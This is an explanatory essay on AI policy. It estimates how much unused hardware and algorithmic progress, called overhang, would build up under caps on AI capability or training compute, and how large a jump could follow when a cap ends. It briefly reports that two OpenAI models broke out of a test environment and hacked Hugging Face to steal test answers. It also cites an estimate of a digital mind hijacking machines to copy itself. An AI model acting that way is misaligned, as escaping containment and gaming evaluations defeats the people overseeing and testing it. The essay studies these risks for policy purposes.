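# Overhang under AI capability ceilings: how unused progress builds up, and what happens when the limit ends

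## What is an overhang, and how could a ceiling on AI create one?

In AI policy, an overhang is the gap between the AI systems that developers could quickly build if nothing stopped them and the weaker systems that a limit allows. Some people worry that this gap widens for as long as the limit stands, so that AI improves abruptly once the limit ends. They raise this mainly as an objection to pausing AI development, because a pause that ended in a sudden jump might leave the world less prepared than no pause at all.

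In the simplest hypothetical case, every country bans all progress in AI capabilities for five years starting tomorrow, everyone obeys, and the ban then lapses completely. Chip companies would have kept working during the ban, so the day after it ended, a developer could train a model with far more computing power than anyone had used before. People who worry about overhang expect that AI would then advance extremely rapidly, perhaps in an outright jump, to the level it would have reached without the ban. Safety researchers would have spent the five years studying old systems, and the rest of society getting used to them. Neither would have much time to study or adjust to each new level of capability.

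A burst of progress after a limit ends requires two conditions, according to *Cruxes for overhang*, published in 2023 by the research group AI Impacts. The limit has to end suddenly, because a government reverses it or developers evade it, and progress has to be able to catch up to where it would have been without the limit. If the limit is permanent, developers never get to build what they could have built without it. If progress restarts at its old speed from where it stopped, a five-year ban delays it by five years and no burst follows. AI Impacts guessed that the outcome would fall somewhere between full catch-up and restarting at the old speed, but said it did not know where.

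### Ceilings, rate limits and the size of the gap

The imaginary ban is an extreme form of capability ceiling, a fixed limit on how capable an AI system may be or on an input used as a proxy for capability. The usual input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, so a law against training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations would also be a ceiling. A rate limit restricts how fast capability, or an input to it, may grow, but sets no fixed maximum. For example, a rule might let developers double the size of their largest training run at most once a year.

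Some policies that slow AI should not produce an overhang. AI Impacts treated a cap on training compute as the central example of a policy that might, and gave raising the cost of compute and slowing the spread of ideas as counterexamples. A tax that makes chips more expensive means that fewer exist when the tax ends, whereas a ceiling leaves the chips in place and forbids one use of them.

Better algorithms can pile up as well as chips. For an example from outside AI, Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, cited a report by the US president's science advisers on a standard problem in production planning. Performance on that problem improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000. Multiplying the two gives the growth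 in effective compute, which is physical computing power times the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

The same split applies to an overhang. Hardware overhang comes from more, better or cheaper chips, such as the five years of chip progress in the imaginary ban. Algorithmic overhang comes from better methods and data that developers know about but do not use at full scale, such as a more efficient training recipe that a laboratory has tried only on small models.

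Because the factors multiply, overhang can be conveniently measured in orders of magnitude, as AI Impacts also suggested. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the thousandfold gain in planning hardware was three orders of magnitude. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives a best guess that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would take 10,000 times, or four orders of magnitude, more effective compute to train than AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022. If that guess were right, and a ceiling held AI at the 20% level until four orders of magnitude of unused progress had built up, the overhang would be enough to reach AGI.

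The arithmetic also shows that the choice of what to cap matters. Say that while a ceiling stands, the computing power a developer can afford grows by a factor *H*, and the efficiency of the best known algorithms by a factor *A*. Under a ceiling on capability itself, developers can use neither gain to build something stronger, and the overhang in orders of magnitude is

log₁₀(*H* × *A*) = log₁₀ *H* + log₁₀ *A*.

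If both factors are ten, the overhang is two orders of magnitude. Under a ceiling on training operations alone, developers can still use better algorithms within the cap, so capability rises slowly and the overhang that builds up is mostly log₁₀ *H*. Some algorithmic improvements also go unused because, as AI Impacts noted, they help only in larger training runs. A compute ceiling should therefore create less overhang than a capability ceiling over the same period, but also hold capability down less firmly.

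### From idle chips to forbidden ones

The term "overhang" is older than any serious proposal to cap AI, and it originally described a gap that arose without a deliberate limit. In *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote about a "hardware overhang", in which computing hardware had advanced far beyond AI theory. Processors ran at two billion steps a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, but nobody knew how to make the processors think. He argued that whoever got the theory right might set off "a huge, discontinuous jolt" as high-grade thinking moved to computer speed. He also suspected a subtler overhang in data, since people had gathered more experimental results than they knew how to use efficiently.

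Two years later, Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman turned the observation into an argument about timing, which Sandberg summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). The argument depends on whether hardware or software is holding AI back. If the obstacle is hardware, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer that any project can afford, leaving little hardware to run extra copies. Any intelligence explosion, meaning very fast progress caused by AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, then has to wait for more chips. If the obstacle is software, chips keep improving for years after they are good enough. There is then plenty of spare hardware when the first human-level program arrives, and its owners can run many copies of it, or run it very fast, almost at once. An AI delayed by a lack of ideas would therefore bring a sharper jump than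 one that comes early.

Sotala estimated that one digital mind could make roughly 12,000 copies of itself. He assumed that a digital mind needs 10¹³ operations a second, that personal computers become a hundred times more powerful than in 2012, and that the mind hijacks no more machines than the best malware of the time had managed. *Hardware overhang* (2018), by the research group AI Impacts, still defined the term in this older sense, as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software for them arrives.

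There is a good objection to an overhang of this accidental kind. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* emphasized the unused resources that a newly capable AI could draw on. Its owners might scale it up by orders of magnitude just by buying hardware, and it might learn a great deal by reading the internet. In an online reading group's discussion of the book, under *Superintelligence 6*, one participant asked why a project would still have those options open. If hardware is cheap and helpful, surely the project was already using a lot of it. If reading the internet makes an AI much better, surely its builders had it read most of the internet on the way to human level. The objection has held up well, since developers of language models trained them on vast quantities of online text and bought chips on an enormous scale long before anyone had to decide whether the models were human-level.

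A ceiling avoids that objection, because a useful resource can go unused when the law forbids using it. "Overhang" gradually took on this meaning in 2023, during the public debate over whether to pause AI development. In February of that year, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that the most advanced efforts might at some point agree to limit the growth rate of the compute they use for new models. It also argued for reaching AGI early, because shorter timelines would probably mean a slower passage from the first AGI to its much stronger successors, "due to less of a compute overhang". In this argument, chips still accumulate without a ceiling, as they did for Sandberg, but the overhang is already a reason not to delay. Later that year, AI Impacts made permission part of the definition, saying that an overhang exists to the extent that leading laboratories could quickly improve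 their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to. AI Impacts also thought that people were overusing the idea, and called the blanket claim that slowing AI creates a dangerous overhang "far too strong".

The change of meaning nearly reversed one policy conclusion. In 2010 Sandberg wondered about "deliberate slowing of Moore's law", the steady improvement of computer chips, so that a late breakthrough in software would find less hardware waiting for it, though he then asked who would want to do that. He was considering a limit as a possible cure for an overhang, whereas by 2023 critics of a pause suspected that a limit would cause one. Both views can be right, because Sandberg meant a limit on making better chips and the critics meant a limit on using them.

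The older worry about copies also still applies. A commenter on AI Impacts' 2023 essay guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but could run it on about eight. These rough figures imply that the training hardware could have run more than a thousand copies of the model. A developer that trained a stronger model after a ceiling ended would likewise have the hardware to run many copies of it.

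Two other current uses of the word are easy to confuse with this one. Steve Newman, in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), used it for the spare potential in the economy before ChatGPT: around 100 million graphics chips a year going mostly into video games, large amounts of digital text, and office work that people already did on computers. In his account, AI companies have been using this up so fast that chips are now scarce, and rental prices have risen even for four-year-old ones. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, used "capability overhang" to mean that models improve faster than people and companies learn to use them. Slower progress in models would shrink this gap rather than widen it, which in his view gives the leading AI companies a commercial reason to like the idea of slowing down. From here on, "overhang" means only the gap that a limit creates.

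### Why the question became practical in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported it, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* put the number of signatures at 1,224 a day later, and Willison (2026) put it at 1,324 on 2 August.

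Who signed the statement matters more than how many people did. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed, along with several of its other founders. So did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, Anca Dragan. Ordinary staff signed in smaller proportions. A tally that thezvi reproduced, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, put the share at about 10% of Anthropic, 3% of OpenAI and 2% of Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the statement's language and that he had discussed the need to slow AI with White House officials.

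They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone. The timing was partly due to an accident. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the alarm after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. The models had then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

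The signers did not necessarily agree on much beyond the request. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement did not go nearly far enough and complained that it was "softpedaling" the danger.

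The signers left open what kind of limit the tools should enforce, the detail that matters most for overhang. Concrete proposals followed within about a week. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) defined pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. One of their options was a limit that rises over time, under which companies could use a model for AI research only some months after it had finished training. Another was a plain ceiling, a temporary pause on all improvement in the most capable models, which they saw as a stopgap. They suggested that one way to enforce the pause would be to make companies use all of their computing power to run existing models. Companies would still have good reason to keep buying chips to serve their customers, and when the pause ended they could switch their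 whole stock to training.

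## How much would pile up under a ceiling?

The simplest estimate assumes that chips and algorithms improve as fast under a ceiling as without one. This may overstate the buildup, since a ceiling could slow research or discourage people from buying chips, but it gives a baseline that is easy to adjust.

Let *h* and *a* be the factors by which a developer's computing power and the efficiency of the best known algorithms grow in one year. In orders of magnitude, usable effective compute then grows each year by

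*g* = log₁₀(*h* × *a*).

Orders of magnitude add up from year to year, so a ceiling on capability that stands for *T* years stores

overhang = *g* × *T*.

At recent rates, hardware grows about 3x a year and algorithmic efficiency about 6x. Together they grow 18x a year, so *g* is about 1.26. After two years the overhang is 18 × 18 = 324x, or 2.5 orders of magnitude, with hardware contributing 9x and algorithms 36x.

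Suppose a developer's computers can train exactly one model at the ceiling in the three months after the ceiling takes effect. Two years later, the developer has nine times the computing power and each model needs only a thirty-sixth as much, so the developer could train 324 such models in three months. Once the ceiling ends, it can use all of that computing power to train a single model instead.

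The gap compounds to about 5,800 times after three years of a ban and about 1.9 million times after five. The 10,000-fold difference that may separate AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks from AGI would build up in a little over three years.

### Where the growth rates come from

The hardware rate is the firmer of the two. It comes from *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that the total computing power of the world's AI chips tripled in 2025. It also estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, by the end of that year. Perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, because data centers take time to install them. Epoch AI cautioned that the record is too short to show a stable trend. But the largest cloud companies were raising their spending by about 70% a year while chips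 became about 30% more cost-effective, which suggested that computing power would keep growing by 2x to 3x a year.

Leading developers' compute has grown faster than the world stock. OpenAI's grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, and the compute used in the largest training runs has grown 4x to 5x a year. For a short ceiling, 4x may be the better value of *h*, since the size of the jump depends on how much compute one developer can put into one training run. But developers can outgrow the world stock only by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used roughly 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with a fifth of the total and quadrupled their compute every year while the total tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years.

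*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated the algorithmic rate of 6x by fitting a statistical model to data on AI models' capabilities, training compute and release dates. At that rate, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year to about a sixth of what it was the year before. The 95% interval ran from 2x to 50x across different families of models, and two other methods in the same paper gave 10x and 20x.

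Other researchers' estimates vary just as much. In a literature review by Epoch AI, central estimates ranged from 3x to 20x a year for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The review's author settled on about 10x a year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, and admitted that this answer might change for trivial reasons.

The review gives several reasons for the spread. An estimate requires each model's training compute, capability and release date. Companies often keep training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so many trend lines are based on only a few models. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million,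 an implausible rate. Statistical models reduce the effect of such outliers but rely on other assumptions, such as that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that without this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than one of the published estimates.

Epoch AI derived a lower rate, 2x to 5x a year, from a simpler check. It compared GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same training compute but scored far better on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. However, none of the published estimates fully counts progress in post-training, the later stage in which developers use methods such as reinforcement learning to make a model better at reasoning and useful tasks. Much of the recent improvement has come from post-training.

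Some of the measured progress would not add to an overhang. Developers can train a model with much less compute through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. But distillation only helps a model reach abilities that a larger model already has. Under a capability ceiling, no stronger model exists to learn from, so distillation would let developers reach the ceiling with less compute but wouldn't help them get far above it. So 6x may overstate the progress that would add to an overhang, even if Ho and colleagues measured it correctly.

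AI companies can see more of this than outsiders can. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. That claim fits the example, in which algorithms account for 62% of the overhang measured in orders of magnitude, but it would also fit 10x or 20x.

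The table shows how many times effective compute would multiply under a two-year capability ceiling, for different yearly growth rates.

| Hardware growth | Algorithms 2x | Algorithms 3x | Algorithms 6x | Algorithms 10x | Algorithms 50x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 16 | 36 | 144 | 400 | 10,000 |
| 3x | 36 | 81 | **324** | 900 | 22,500 |
| 4x | 64 | 144 | 576 | 1,600 | 40,000 |
| 5x | 100 | 225 | 900 | 2,500 | 62,500 |

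The results range from 1.2 to 4.8 orders of magnitude, mostly because of differences in algorithmic growth. Raising hardware growth from 2x to 5x makes the two-year overhang about six times larger, while raising algorithmic growth from 2x to 50x makes it 625 times larger. An overhang of 10,000x would take more than six and a half years to build up at the slowest rates in the table and 20 months at the fastest.

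The formula also assumes that *g* stays constant, but it may be rising. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from an investigation by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models are probably improving at least twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research. Doubling *g* in the example would square the two-year overhang, from 324x to about 105,000x. However, a ceiling would also limit the AI systems that do the research.

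The change was even sharper in OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training. Cotra and Denain (2026) reported in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Multiplying *g* by seven would be a mistake, partly because capability scores did not speed up as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) also proposed, as the default hypothesis, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power within a few months. If that is right, the steep part of the curve comes from using up a backlog and does not show how fast a new one would form.

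### A cap on compute stores less than a cap on capability

The 324x figure applies to a ceiling on capability itself. Suppose the law instead caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations, and the largest runs are already at the cap. Developers cannot put their ninefold growth in computing power into one run, but they can use better algorithms. After two years, the best legal model is as capable as one that would have needed 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations with the old algorithms. Only the ninefold growth in computing power has gone unused.

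When the two-year limit ends, developers can reach 324 times the original effective compute under either type of ceiling. The whole increase comes after a capability ceiling ends, but only the last 9x comes after a compute ceiling ends, because AI has already advanced by 36x during the limit. The compute ceiling therefore leads to a much smaller jump. Someone who wants time to prepare for AI at today's level would see the 36x advance as a serious failure, while someone who mainly fears the jump might prefer the compute ceiling.

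A capability ceiling has a different weakness, which is that many more organizations can afford to reach it as algorithms improve. With algorithms improving 6x a year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train at the start takes only 2.8 × 10²⁴ two years later. Regulators would also have to measure what models can do, which is harder than counting operations.

Anthropic's disclosures suggest that a cap at 10²⁶ imposed in January 2026 would have been quite loose. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) wrote that the figure includes reinforcement learning and considered the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since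 Kaplan's claim covered only "most" models.

It might become looser still. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his article. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. Under a cap on single runs, developers could use their extra chips to find better algorithms, so hardware growth would still contribute to progress indirectly.

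A cap on a different input would let capability keep growing by other routes. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a broad index of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. A ceiling on pretraining loss alone would have treated them as about equal. Lorica also relayed a warning from Anthropic that laboratories held at a pretraining limit could spend the time finding better ways to train models. Any methods that lowered the loss would go unused until the limit rose, and would add to the algorithmic overhang.

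Methods that help only in large training runs add to the overhang under a compute ceiling. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model at a time. It might cut the compute needed by 1.1x at 10²⁰ operations but by 4x at 10²⁵. In the running example, suppose that 4x of the yearly 6x works under the cap and the remaining 1.5x appears only in bigger runs. After two years, AI under the cap has advanced by 16x instead of 36x and the overhang is about 20x instead of 9x, so the product of the two is still 324x.

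Nobody knows how large the scale-dependent part is. The Epoch AI review describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ operations gives a factor of more than 20,000, which suggests that much of what looks like steady invention came from running a few good ideas at larger scale. But no experiment used more than 10¹⁸ operations, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. Davidson suspects that the effect is small over a single year, because companies compare new algorithms with recent ones and their runs do not grow much in between. In his hypothetical example, holding compute fixed reduces the yearly gain from about 3x to 2.5x. His view seems the better guide for a ceiling lasting a year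 or two, because developers would start from runs that are already very large.

### What a 324-fold gap means in ability

As a rough rule, capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so each tenfold increase in compute raises capability by about the same amount. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that amount at about one standard deviation of human performance, with big error bars. Part of the evidence is that GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams, with perhaps 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute. At that rate, an overhang of 324x would add between 1.7 and 2.5 standard deviations. A student who improved that much would go from the middle of the class to between the top 5% and the top 1%.

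The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, allows a similar calculation with newer models. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. If training compute grew 4.5x a year in that period and algorithmic efficiency 6x, effective compute grew by about 3.8 orders of magnitude, and each order of magnitude corresponded to a little over 7 points. An overhang of 324x would then correspond to about 18 points, the gap between GPT-4o and o3. 机器之心 reported that in November 2026, Anthropic's strongest internal model was 7 points ahead of its strongest public one on the company's own version of the index.

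The estimate in points varies much less than the estimate in effective compute. If algorithms improve only 2x a year, the two-year overhang falls to 36x, but each order of magnitude must have raised past scores by more, so the estimate is 17 points. If they improve 50x a year, the overhang is 22,500x and the estimate is 19 points. A two-year capability ceiling stores a little less than two years of ordinary progress, however that progress divides between chips and algorithms.

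The pace of ordinary progress makes more difference. The best score on the index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. At the average pace from April 2024 until Gemini 3 Pro, about 17 points a year, about 29 points would build up under the same ceiling.

The length of task that AI can handle may be easier to picture than points on an index. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured software tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, they estimated that the length of task models complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. Two years at that pace would multiply it by about 100. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so they would go from about three days of skilled work to more than a year.

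## Would chips and algorithms keep improving while their use was capped?

The estimate of 324x assumes that chip makers and researchers would carry on as before while a ceiling stopped developers from using the results. Some critics of the overhang argument think this is wrong. Chip companies make what customers will pay for, and a ceiling takes away one of the main reasons to buy chips.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a LessWrong post drafted in August 2023 and published later, predicts that a pause would reduce demand for nearly all the inputs to AI progress. It divides these inputs into hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, which ranges from software for managing large training runs to groups of very capable people working on the same problem. Chip companies would spend less on research and expand production more slowly, AI companies would fund less work on algorithms,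 and fewer people would enter the field. The author would be much less surprised by a spike at the end of a pause if it held back only one input while the others grew at full speed.

The main evidence was the chip shortage of 2023, when manufacturers failed to keep up with a boom. The author took this as a sign that they were cautious about expanding. They might become even more cautious if their largest customers suddenly needed fewer chips.

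A commenter drew a different lesson from the shortage, arguing that a modest fall in demand would shorten the queue for chips before it reduced production. There may be physical limits on how fast anyone can build factories, and Nvidia had a near-monopoly, which lets a company raise its profits by producing less. Either would leave customers wanting more chips than they can get. This fits the market in 2026 fairly well. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for the output of AI models appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

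The same commenter calculated that a three-year pause would end with a 32,000-fold jump in the size of the largest training run. Chips would contribute 64x, algorithms another 64x and bigger budgets 8x. The figure for chips is much too high because it assumes a dollar buys four times as much computing power every year. At the 30% annual improvement Epoch AI reports, a dollar would buy only 2.2 times as much after three years. Most of the recent growth in computing power has come from higher spending, which a ceiling could discourage.

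The stock of chips would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. The world's stock tripled in 2025. If spending stayed flat after a year like that and chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, the stock would triple again over the next two years, compared with ninefold growth at the recent rate. If spending instead fell by half at once and stayed there, the stock would still double over the same period.

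### Most chips do not train the largest models

Several commenters thought the answer depends on what the limit covers. One agreed that only hardware would keep improving meaningfully during a thorough pause on all AI research, but considered such a pause unrealistic. This commenter thought that about 90% of the overhang problem would remain if the law stopped only the largest training runs.

Current figures support that reply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) found that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly in 2025 between serving customers and doing research and development. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the final training runs that produce finished models took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments and other training.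 Together, these figures imply that final runs use about 5% of OpenAI's computing power. The five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so if the other four resembled OpenAI, final runs at all five took less than 2.5% of the world total.

A ban on those runs would free a small number of chips in a market that is short of them. A pause by a single company would matter even less to chip makers. In the model from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), compute keeps growing while one laboratory waits, so a pause delays the end of the period of rapid progress by less than the length of the pause.

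The commenter who gave the 90% figure also argued that a cap would give trailing firms a new reason to invest, because the leaders could no longer pull away. A newcomer could catch up and be ready to compete when the limit ended. This effect could be brief, since the best models with downloadable weights are about four months behind the best closed ones. Their developers might reach a fixed ceiling within months and then face the same incentives as the leaders.

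The original poster reasonably answered much of this by asking what would happen if the pause lasted ten years. One commenter thought existing commitments would sustain spending on chip research for a few years, and that people would stay out of the field only if a pause had lasted at least five years and everyone expected it to continue. The demand argument is therefore weak for a ceiling of a year or two and much stronger for one of ten. But by the time demand fell substantially, several years of unused progress would already have built up.

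### How a ceiling weakens the feedback loops

Customers might also want fewer chips if models stopped improving. AI Impacts' essay on overhang lists several ways that AI progress affects later progress, and a ceiling would weaken most of them.

Revenue pays for chips and researchers. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, found that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which takes about a year at the current pace. If better models caused most of that growth, a capability ceiling would slow revenue growth a great deal, and chip purchases would then grow more slowly too, though a company could still find new customers for a model that never improved.

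Investment could rise or fall under a ceiling. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies fund their spending largely with outside investment, so the effect depends on what investors expect. They would invest less if they expected the ceiling to last, but if they expected it to end in two years, they would have a reason to fund chip purchases beforehand, which would add to the overhang. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that uncertainty about returns already holds back investment in compute, so a ceiling with no clear end date would probably reduce investment overall.

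A ceiling's effects on talent and data would mostly make the overhang smaller. Progress helps a laboratory recruit and keep researchers, and it makes the field more exciting to join. Stronger models can also produce useful training data, or attract users whose conversations become data, but existing models would still do some of this under a ceiling. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies might generate data early and store it for training later.

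AI research tools may now be the most important feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that research productivity had risen by about 9% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index since early 2025. They based this on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and thought the estimate was very likely too high. If the index would otherwise rise by 15 points a year, researchers would miss up to a 3.6-fold gain in productivity after one year under a ceiling.

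However, that loss is relative to progress without a ceiling. The 324x estimate uses recent growth rates, which researchers achieved with today's tools or worse ones, and a ceiling would not take those tools away. Not having better tools would mainly keep algorithmic progress from speeding up. When the ceiling ended, AI capabilities could still jump by a large amount, even if they fell well short of where they would have been without it.

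Backlash works in the opposite direction from the other loops, because frightening new abilities can lead the public, governments or companies to slow AI down. A ceiling would keep such abilities from appearing. AI Impacts judged that the loops together speed up progress, which makes a full return to the unrestricted path less likely. The loops through revenue and chip purchases are slower than the loop through research tools, so a short ceiling might end before the slower loops had much effect.

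### What happens to algorithms when compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put numbers on one of these links. They measured capability by the length of software task that AI completes half the time, and made it depend on effective training compute. The efficiency of algorithms, A, improves in their model at the rate

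dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the compute that developers use for experiments. The exponent λ controls how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If E stays constant, algorithms keep improving but at an ever slower percentage rate. For steady growth in A, researchers need steady growth in E, and the long-run growth rate of A is λ/β times that of E.

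From 2019 to 2025, task length and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Given this, the model implies that growth in task length is proportional to growth in compute, so halving compute growth would halve growth in task length. By the same reasoning, slower compute growth would shrink the overhang. If experimental compute grew 1.7x a year instead of 3x, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, algorithms would eventually improve about 2.4x a year instead of 6x. Over two years at those rates, the total improvement would be about 6x instead of 36x.

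Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute, so plotting task length against compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both. A single slope fitted all 30 data points quite well (R² = 0.91, or 0.95 after correcting for how efficiently each developer had divided compute between model size and training data). The lines flattened slightly at the high-compute end, and the researchers did not consider the result decisive.

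The test supports the link from compute to capability. But the size of an overhang depends on whether a shortage of experiments slows the discovery of better algorithms, and the test cannot show that it does, because the algorithms within each family stay fixed.

The researchers illustrated the effect with OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time is delayed by seven years. Task length now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the faster of the trends these forecasts started from. Compute growth has not sped up to match. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute spending was rising about 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. It therefore looks doubtful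 that task length is strictly proportional to compute, and a likely reason is that AI is doing a growing share of research work.

Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes that experimental compute is the only input to research, so millions of AI researchers would find new algorithms no faster than a few people with the same chips. This rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, and they acknowledged that their forecasts hold only until one begins. Adding human researchers to the model made little difference, as halving compute growth then cut the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%.

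Other evidence suggests that researchers can find many algorithms with little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations in the pretraining of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, or under a limit of eight H100 chips. The estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they understate the compute the research used. Requirements were also rising about 2.5x a year. If that continued, a typical innovation that needs substantial compute would take around 10²⁴ operations by 2028. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would still allow it, and a cap low enough to prevent it would also prohibit far more than the largest training runs.

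*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives compute a much larger role. Earlier research estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for a less than 100-fold gain at small scales. Two changes whose benefits grow with scale, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, produced 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured in orders of magnitude.

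How much unused progress builds up under a ceiling depends partly on why so many gains depend on scale. Good ideas may naturally work better in larger runs, in which case a compute cap would leave some of their benefit unused until it ended. But Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that researchers found methods suited to large runs because they expected to make large runs. A cap would then give them reason to shift their effort toward improving methods that work below it. Barnett likewise expects scarcity to push research toward methods that use less compute. If so, more of the progress would be usable during the cap, and less would be left to add to a jump afterward.

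### Why the date of a halt matters

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a forecasting model in which research depends on human labor, AI labor and compute. One of its milestones is the automated coder. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an AI company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

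One of the model's developers simulated what would happen if compute for both experiments and training stopped growing, using estimates from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in the group. With no halt, the automated coder arrived in 2030 and superintelligence about 16 months later. Halting compute growth at the start of 2027 delayed the automated coder until 2039, about twelve years after the halt instead of three. Halting it at the start of 2029 delayed the automated coder only until March 2031, about 2.2 years after the halt instead of 1.2.

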